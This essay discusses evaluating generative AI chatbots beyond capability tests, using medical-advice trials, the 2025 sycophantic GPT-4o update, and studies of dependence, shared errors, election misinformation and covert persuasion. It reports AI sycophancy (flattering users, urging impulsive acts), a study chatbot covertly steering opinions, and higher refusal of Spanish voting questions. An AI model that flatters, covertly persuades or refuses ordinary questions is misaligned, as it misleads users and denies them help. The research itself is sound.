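*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes testing generative AI in three layers. Capability tests examine the model on its own. Human interaction tests examine what happens when people use it. Systemic impact tests look for effects on institutions and society, some of which emerge only at scale. As *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarises, the last two layers are included because capability tests can give early signs of harm but are not sufficient evidence of harm in the real world.

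A large experiment on medical advice has since shown how much a chatbot's results can differ between the capability and interaction layers. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had three doctors write ten descriptions of everyday medical problems and agree on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

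The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Participants read one or two of the descriptions as if the symptoms were their own, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers.

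| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing a response and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

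Information was lost in both directions between the participants and the models. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message described only part of the problem. Only seven of those participants supplied more symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, but participants often left it out of their final answers. The models typically suggested about two conditions and only 34% of their suggestions were correct, so participants had to pick out the right one, and they did little better than chance. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

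The usual pre-release tests would not have predicted these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical licensing questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients did better than real people, varied less, and gave little indication of what real people would find difficult.

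The experiment is limited because it ran in 2024 with models that developers have since replaced, and its participants were not actually ill or frightened. The scoring also favoured long lists of conditions, since only one had to match, and participants named just 1.33 on average. This may explain part of the gap between people and models. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether their users will do better too.

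Results also depend on who the users are. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students in which those with a language model identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students probably know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to reject. An insurer that tested its chatbot on its own claims staff could get similarly encouraging results and learn little about how well it would work for its members. NIST asks that participants in such tests represent the relevant population and that the conditions resemble actual use.

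The insurer could give members a realistic letter from a clinic and their own plan card, then ask them to find out whether to go ahead with a scan. Half would use the chatbot and half the telephone line or the plan booklet. The insurer should score what members decide rather than rely on satisfaction ratings, because a correct answer that they misunderstand can still cause harm. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a product-search experiment in which people found a chatbot more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

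The test also needs enough questions to catch infrequent errors. If 2% of coverage answers are wrong, a trial of 50 questions has about a 36% chance of containing no errors (0.98⁵⁰). With 300 questions, the chance is well below 1%. Simulated users can help find obvious faults cheaply before the insurer recruits real ones. A short trial with either group cannot reveal dependence that takes months to form.

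NIST is also working on tests closer to actual use. Its August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's goals and the system's real-world effects.

### Decide what to change

NIST suggests that organisations set minimum performance standards for release and plan how to halt a system that proves too dangerous. The insurer should set its standards before it sees the test results, because after a year of work and expense, a manager who had hoped for an error rate of 0.5% may find reasons to accept 2%.

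The insurer can decide whether to release each of the chatbot's functions separately. It could release the parts that find forms, deadlines and clinic addresses, narrow the coverage function by sending questions about prior approval to staff, and delay the service in other languages until the error rate in those languages falls. It could leave out predictions about appeals altogether.

Such decisions are harder when the evidence conflicts, as it did for OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Its longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through review.

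The model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that those rules had an entire section on sycophancy.

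Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed this against the test results and users' approval, and decided to launch. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its early assessment, OpenAI thought several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might together have caused the problem. One change trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The trial with users also relied on ratings, along with stated preferences and patterns of use. The trial was therefore poor evidence against sycophancy, because a flattering model could do well in it for the same reason it did well in training.

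OpenAI said it would now treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' judgement and user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an optional early trial of some updates, and publicly announce even subtle changes. It admitted it had not focused on the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had grown over the previous year. A company's description of how people use its chatbot can therefore become outdated while the product is still available.

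This is OpenAI's own account, and its explanation of the cause was provisional, but it is useful evidence about the review process because the company had little to gain from admitting that it overruled its testers. The insurer also has to deal with updates from the developer that supplies its model. An update could change how the chatbot treats members even if nobody at the insurer changes the instructions, so the insurer should review the chatbot again when it gets a new version of the model.

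### Record who accepted the remaining risk

Some errors will remain after a company has made every reasonable change. NIST suggests in its playbook that organisations list these risks and mark which they have accepted, transferred to someone else or done little to reduce. Under the framework itself, executives are responsible for decisions about risk, and ISO/IEC has headings for recording, reporting and approving the results of an assessment.

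A useful entry in the insurer's record would include a person's name, an estimate, a reason and an end date. For example, the head of member services might accept up to 500 wrong copayment answers a year (an invented figure) for the next six months, provided the insurer pays the difference whenever a member relies on one. A later reviewer couldn't check an entry that read "residual hallucination risk is low."

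If the insurer responds to a fault by adding a warning, the record should list that risk as partly transferred to members. Calling it "mitigated by disclaimer" hides who will bear the loss when the warning fails.

Outsiders usually cannot see these records. In July 2026, NIST released draft guidance and templates for public documentation of AI systems, which could eventually give companies a common format. Even a short public summary of the tests, the remaining faults and the person responsible would help members and regulators judge the insurer's decision.

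### Reviews that cannot stop a release

The main objection to pre-release review is that a company can complete every step and release the chatbot anyway. Its reviewers usually work for the people who want to launch it. NIST lets organisations choose which parts of its framework to apply and says that the actions it lists are not a checklist. OpenAI ran several kinds of tests, and some of its experienced testers noticed that something was wrong, but it still released the update to the public.

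Stanford tied its ethics and society review to grant funding. Researchers submit a statement with their grant application that describes their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from different fields then questions them over one to two weeks and makes a recommendation to the funder, which holds back the money until the process is complete. Michael Bernstein, one of the review's founders, calls it "a gate to funding" in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*.

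The panel can press researchers whose promises are vague. In an example from Stanford HAI, a team building a decision tool for doctors promises to "augment, not replace" their judgement. The panel might reply that this principle is not enough on its own and ask how the design puts it into practice. An insurer's reviewers could ask the same about a promise that "staff will monitor the chatbot". If no feasible safeguard is enough, the Stanford panel tells the funder that it does not believe the benefits outweigh the risks.

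By November 2024, the panels had reviewed more than 160 proposals for over $67 million of AI-related research. In a survey and interviews from the first year, every researcher was willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The researchers were also judging a process that controlled their funding, and a changed design does not prove that anyone avoided harm. Still, the results suggest that compulsory review can alter projects without driving researchers away.

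A company has no outside funder to withhold money, but it can create a similar check. The company's insurer could require that nobody switch on the chatbot until someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch date has signed off. NIST recommends involving experts who did not build the system, or independent assessors. Neither arrangement is fully independent while the company pays the reviewer and can overrule a refusal.

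Giving reviewers this power could let vague doubts hold up many good products. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. But it could have responded to a tester's doubt by delaying the update a few days and testing for the suspected problem, rather than choosing only between launching and cancelling. If the doubt had proved unfounded, the delay would have been a small disruption compared with withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people.

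The fear of lawsuits that Ramakrishnan describes may also lead companies to keep vague review records, but they may then struggle to show that they took reasonable care.

Outsiders assessing the insurer can ask which releases its reviewers have narrowed, delayed or refused, and on what evidence. If the reviewers have approved dozens of products over several years without changing any, the products may all have been excellent, but more likely the reviewers had no power to object.

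## Harms that build up in one user over time

A reviewer can approve every answer a chatbot gives and still miss the harm to someone who received hundreds of them. Suppose 200,000 of an insurer's members use its chatbot and have five conversations a year on average, but 2,000 of them have fifty. Many of those 2,000 are probably seriously ill or fighting over a refused claim, and an average satisfaction score for all users would not show whether the chatbot was harming them.

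With repeated use, a chatbot may strengthen a user's false belief by agreeing with it. The user may also become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, see less of other people or lose a skill. The chatbot's safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer. Most of the research concerns general-purpose chatbots and companion chatbots, which can sustain a personal relationship with the user. Few people will form such a relationship with an insurance chatbot, but some will talk to it about a frightening diagnosis.

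### Agreement that strengthens a false belief

A health plan member might tell a chatbot she suspects that a claims reviewer has a grudge against her. The chatbot replies that her suspicion is understandable. Its next reply draws on that one and may go a little further. After several evenings she could be certain, and spend the appeal period writing a complaint about the reviewer instead of getting a letter from her doctor.

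Cheng and colleagues tested one step of this process. In one experiment, participants read about a dispute in which most people thought the user was wrong, then read a chatbot reply that either supported the user or did not. In another, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the sycophantic version raised or lowered scores on seven-point scales.

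| | Read about a dispute (804 people) | Discussed their own (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The final version of the paper, published in 2026, covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot reduced willingness to make amends. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may explain part of the effect.

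These were experiments, so they are good evidence that sycophancy caused the difference. However, they compared two chatbots, and some of the difference may be because the blunter one made people more willing to apologise. They also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, so they do not show that a belief hardens over months.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a later, three-week experiment in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. People normally preferred advice from friends and family to advice from AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. This small effect appeared early and persisted. It came mainly from feeling understood,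 with no sign that greater certainty played a part. The experiment is therefore better evidence that flattery changes where people go for advice than that it gradually strengthens their beliefs. Evidence that chatbots feed delusions still comes largely from individual cases, which cannot show how often this happens.

A content filter can block a reply that praises a violent plan, but most sycophancy looks harmless. In an example The Decoder quotes from research by Cheng and colleagues, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". To find sycophancy in its own chatbot, the insurer could check whether the chatbot's position on a claim shifted during a conversation without new facts from the member.

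### Emotional dependence

Researchers usually measure emotional dependence by asking whether people feel they need the chatbot and are upset when they cannot use it. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

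By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Since everyone used the chatbot, holidays or the time of year could account for both changes. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or something else, such as a bereavement, may have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness.

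The randomly assigned differences are better evidence of cause, and they do not all suggest harm. People who used voice became less dependent than those who typed, especially with the engaging voice, although heavy use reduced this advantage. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended topics did. All of these effects were small. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes of use a day, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

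In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal calculations of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to produce five versions that differed in warmth. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed emotion and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned one version to each of 2,028 UK adults, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

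At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to four points. Yet people with a warm version felt about six points sadder when conversations ended and more strongly intended to seek AI companionship in future. They did not find the chatbot more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better.

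About 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. This pattern is much milder than addiction, but Kirk and colleagues treat it as a sign that dependence may be forming. About one more person showed it for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm version also discussed emotional topics. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, warmth probably caused the increase.

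Other trials have been less worrying. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. The trial found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming. A trial of that size could easily miss a modest effect, but daily use alone does not prove dependence.

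A content filter could flag a message in which a user says they cannot live without the chatbot, but it would find nothing unusual in a user's fortieth daily "good morning", because the words are the same as on the first day. Records of how often and when each person uses the chatbot would show this pattern. An insurer that deploys a chatbot should still interpret such records cautiously, since a member who uses it often may be having chemotherapy and simply have a lot of claims.

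### Loneliness and time with other people

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person did. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford research review, describes a six-week study in which an AI wellbeing app improved college students' resilience and sense of connection but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

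Studies that follow people for longer give more cause for concern, but they do not establish what causes what. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The researchers estimate the size of this indirect link by multiplying its two parts, measured in standard deviations:

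−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would be about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower in wellbeing through this route. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so people may have lost touch with friends first and then turned to the chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not return, and the results could differ for them.

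In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year to try to separate the effect of chatbot use on loneliness from the effect of loneliness on chatbot use. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, greater chatbot use predicted greater loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they found only that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. They call the work exploratory and urge caution.

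Both the hopeful and the worrying findings may be right. A chatbot could make one lonely evening easier while the habit leaves less time for friends. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more trouble controlling their use. People who already have few friends may be at greater risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among those who also sought emotional support from companions, although this too is a correlation.

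If a user cancels a dinner to keep chatting, a filter can't detect it, and the company won't know unless the user mentions it. To find out, the company would have to ask users about their lives outside the product. An insurer, for example, would need a good reason to ask such questions, and its members might reasonably refuse to answer.

### Loss of skill

People who let a chatbot do a task get less practice at it. The best evidence comes from education. Walker and colleagues found 52 papers with strong causal evidence in a collection that had reached 1,686 by June 2026. Students tended to learn more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

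Rismanchian and colleagues compared written maths problems with graph problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. After ChatGPT's release, students on an online maths platform spent less time practising written problems than graph problems. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the written problems relative to the graph ones. This comparison helps to rule out causes that would affect both kinds of problem, such as a general decline in effort.

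Contractor and Reyes asked 211 US undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay, using either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more about the subject immediately afterward and a week later. Students who had mainly used AI to draft their essays wrote better essays at the time, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without AI. Because the students chose how to use the AI, drafting with it may not have caused this difference.

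Making people work harder for an answer does not always help them learn. In an experiment with 199 college students, Cao and colleagues found that those who immediately received the answer and an explanation learned more than those whose chatbot gave hints first. Students also often enjoyed AI tools that did not improve their learning, so companies could not rely on satisfaction ratings to detect a loss of skill.

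The research is also limited because most of it covers college students over short periods, and most papers in the Stanford collection have not been peer reviewed. Favourable summaries deserve particular suspicion, because an audit described by Barshay (2026) in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* found serious flaws in studies that combine the results of earlier research. But findings have become more encouraging over the past year. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, had found that early studies clearly showed harm from AI without guardrails, but after reading more than 75 studies he sees some cause for optimism.

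Few health plan members want to become experts on insurance, and most lose nothing important by letting a chatbot fill in their forms, unless the chatbot is unavailable or wrong. A member who has never had to read the plan will find it harder to notice a false answer and will get less from advice to "check your plan documents". Quoting the relevant plan clause with each answer would help here too, especially if the chatbot explains how the clause applies.

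A well-written appeal letter contains nothing a filter should block. A filter cannot detect whether the member understands the letter's argument or could defend it if the insurer's staff called with questions.

### Safeguards in long conversations

As a conversation grows, the insurer's standing instructions become a smaller share of the text the chatbot processes for each reply. If the instructions run to 300 words and the conversation to 15,000, the instructions make up about 2% of the text. Developers train models to give instructions priority, so their influence does not shrink in proportion, but the pattern set by earlier messages can counteract that influence. This may help explain why most failures in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues came after the first reply.

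Even a safeguard that never weakens is more likely to fail at some point in a long conversation. Suppose that it works on 99.5% of risky messages and that failures are independent (invented assumptions). The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

for *n* risky messages. That is about 5% for ten messages and 39% for a hundred. A company that tests only short conversations will therefore underestimate the risk to its heaviest users.

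OpenAI tests its models separately on long conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models at the time were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. It also reports that the newer model's safety held up better as conversations about self-harm and suicide grew longer. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

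A separate message filter can score the hundredth message in the same way as the first, whereas the model itself might become less reliable over a long conversation. But the filter can miss a meaning spread over several messages. A user might mention losing a job, say an hour later that they have given away their pet, and then ask how many tablets are in a standard packet. The filter would have to read all three messages together to recognise the danger.

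### How many users show signs of distress

In the same October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT's users showed signs of serious trouble. The Australian Psychological Society, in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, converted the first two estimates into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The third number is calculated the same way.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
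|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows should not be added together. OpenAI also warns that the figures could change materially as its methods improve. When a condition is rare, small errors in detection have a large effect. A result of 0.07% could come from a detector that finds half of a group making up 0.14% of users and never raises a false alarm. It could equally come from one that finds 80% of a group making up 0.05% and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, in which case more than two fifths of the people it flagged would be false alarms. (Both detectors are invented.)

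The estimates do not show whether ChatGPT caused the distress. It has so many users that many would be psychotic or suicidal even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know how users were before they began using it, or compare them with similar people who did not use it. But a company can have a duty to respond well to a crisis even if it did not cause it.

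OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so some of these judgements were open to dispute.

Rates from ChatGPT do not apply directly to an insurer, because its members are discussing illness and money. At a hypothetical rate of one in 2,000, an insurer whose chatbot has a million conversations a year would have 500 that contain a sign of suicidal thoughts. It would need trained staff ready to take those conversations, even though the chatbot is only meant to answer questions about benefits.

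### Design choices and the pressure against them

A company can reduce some of these risks through design, but it may lose money or users by doing so. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to reduce flattery, unless it becomes as obvious as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

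The same problem affects tone. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, when a warm chatbot is most appealing. In their experiment, moderate warmth produced more attachment than any other setting, including the warmest, and they estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already close to that moderate level. Extreme coldness has drawbacks too. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the study, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

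The insurer could reasonably choose a polite, fairly plain tone, since warmth did not make the chatbot more helpful. It should test separately whether the chatbot agrees with members too readily. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy had its effect whether the replies sounded human or machine-like, so an impersonal chatbot can still tell members what they want to hear.

Removing a chatbot's memory may do little to prevent dependence. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, access to earlier conversations made people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend, but had no effect on their wellbeing and little on most other measures. Removing memory would also force a health insurer's member with a long illness to explain everything again. Privacy is a stronger reason for limits. People in every version of the experiment felt comfortable disclosing personal information, and the insurer's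 members might regret what they had disclosed. The insurer could keep the facts of a claim and delete the rest after a short period.

ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions. Firm limits on session length are harder to defend, because heavy use may not cause the loneliness linked to it and a limit could cut off someone in a crisis. Sudden changes to a chatbot can also hurt users who are already attached to it. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes research by Laestadius and colleagues in which users of the companion chatbot Replika felt intense loss when the company altered or ended the relationship. A company that wants to make a companion less intimate should probably do so gradually and tell users in advance.

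Companies that earn money from subscriptions or advertising have a reason to prompt users to return. An insurer's reminder that an appeal is due on Friday helps the member, but a notification saying that the chatbot misses them serves the company. The insurer could allow only messages tied to a task the member has started, and have the chatbot end a conversation once it has answered the question instead of suggesting another topic.

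Handing a conversation to a person is the most direct response to serious distress. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes OpenAI's plans to make emergency services and expert help easier to reach and to let users add trusted contacts. The company had also begun sending some sensitive conversations to a different model, which may produce better replies but doesn't connect the user with a person.

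An insurer earns nothing from long conversations, so it has little reason to make members dependent on its chatbot, but it saves money when they don't reach its staff. If 3% of a million conversations a year went to a person at $8 each, the cost would be $240,000 (invented figures). A manager with a target for reducing calls would be tempted to make the transfer hard to find. The insurer could judge that manager by how many members had their problem solved, and exclude transfers for distress from any cost target. It should also transfer members who keep asking about the same refused claim. By the fourth conversation the chatbot has probably told them everything it can, and someone with the authority to reopen the claim may be able to settle it.

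## Harms that arise across many users

In a hypothetical case, 30,000 members of a health insurer each ask its chatbot once, in the first week of January, whether their new plan still covers a common asthma inhaler. None of them uses the chatbot enough to become dependent on it. But if it wrongly tells them all that the plan doesn't, many may ration an inhaler they could have refilled.

Chatbots can also shift many people's opinions slightly, make their writing more alike, draw readers away from the websites that supply the chatbots' information, and serve some groups worse than others. People can detect these harms only by looking at many conversations together.

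### One error for everyone

Suppose a million people ask the same factual question. In one case, each asks a different source, such as a friend or a clerk, and every source has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. In the other, they all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer, and that answer has a 5% chance of being wrong.

| | A million independent sources | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
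| Expected number of people with a wrong answer | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance that everyone gets the right answer | Practically zero | 95% |
| Chance that everyone gets the wrong answer | Practically zero | 5% |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the expected number) | About 218 | About 218,000 |

If each wrong answer does the same harm, the shared model does no more harm on average than separate sources that are wrong equally often. It does more harm when the damage grows faster than the number of people affected. For example, a government office might cope with 50,000 people who missed a deadline but not with a million.

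Shared errors are also harder for users to notice. Two friends with independent sources would get conflicting answers about 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), which would prompt them to check. If they both asked the shared model, they would always get the same answer. But once the company finds a shared error, one correction fixes it for everyone who asks afterwards.

Average accuracy is 95% in both cases, so a reviewer also needs to know how many people ask each question. If each answer to twenty popular questions has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one is wrong for everyone who asks it. The insurer should therefore rank questions by how many members ask them and how much an error would cost. Its staff could check the answers to the top fifty questions by hand and recheck them whenever the plan or the model changes.

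### Where real chatbots differ

Real chatbots don't give everyone the same answer, because their replies vary by chance and members have different plans and word their questions differently. Many people also use more than one chatbot or check with someone else. An error is therefore likely to reach only some of the people who ask.

The alternatives are not fully independent either. Local newspapers may reprint the same agency report, and telephone staff may read from the same faulty script. The useful comparison is how much the sources' errors overlap.

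*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures this overlap among software agents that answered 50 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. The number of independent forecasters that *N* such agents are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × correlation)

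For ten agents, this is about 1.4. A market of ten honest agents was no more accurate than one agent working alone. A person who opens a second chat window to check an answer therefore gets much less than a second opinion.

Switching to another company's model may help less than people expect, because different models can give the same bad answer. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that seemed to follow a simple formula. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. The match does not prove that officials used a chatbot.

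Researchers call heavy reliance on the same or similar models "monoculture". *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any measure of it depends on which models and questions researchers choose and how much agreement they expect from independent models. For example, two models that both answer easy questions correctly will often agree, and that agreement is not a fault.

### Wrong answers about voting

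Elections are a good test of shared errors because millions of people need the same few facts by the same date. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test for the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features.

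In a nonprofit's October 2026 sample, 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error, and Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of these errors. These figures are interim, and the nonprofit planned to publish its full methodology with the final results in early November.

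The number of voters a chatbot misleads depends on both its error rate and how many people use it. If one chatbot has ten times as many users as another (an invented figure), a 10% error rate on the first misleads about three times as many people as a 33% error rate on the second.

An earlier test, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), asked six models 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish. It found a similar error rate and a large gap between languages.

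| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete, all six models | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or wrong, all six models | 12% | 18% |
| Accurate and complete, GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Accurate and complete, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Accurate and complete, Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

The researchers asked each question once and chose states with changing or disputed rules, so the national rates may be lower. They tested every model except Muse Spark through developer interfaces, which they acknowledge may lack safeguards found in the consumer products.

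The same models did much better with questions that contained false claims about election fraud, and none of them endorsed such claims in more than 4% of its English answers. Developers have probably worked harder on conspiracy theories than on postal voting deadlines, though an error about a deadline can prevent someone from voting.

Refusals add to the language gap. In Gardner's test, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A Spanish-speaking voter cannot see this difference from their own conversation. A company can miss it too if it counts only wrong answers or reports one average for all languages.

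### Small political and commercial slants

A company could slant its chatbot's answers slightly, on purpose or by accident, without any single answer looking wrong. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested deliberate slanting on 3,160 registered voters in three US states.

Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Two other groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

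| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change in support could be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The hidden version brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers paid participants to chat and added features that encouraged talk about economics.

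Rarity explains only part of the difference. Even among people who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. These arguments were short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing may also have contributed, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade.

Hidden persuasion also had a commercial downside, because participants who received it rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

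The experiment is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into other subjects, but less so about people who ask chatbots for political advice. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also reduced accuracy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour as well as attitudes.

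Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. The share of voters who ask can be much larger, because each may have many conversations and needs to ask only once. If each user had 200 conversations during a campaign (an invented figure), up to 2% of users could have asked at that rate. In the UK, nearly 5% of voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the May 2026 local elections, according to Erikson's *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (2026).

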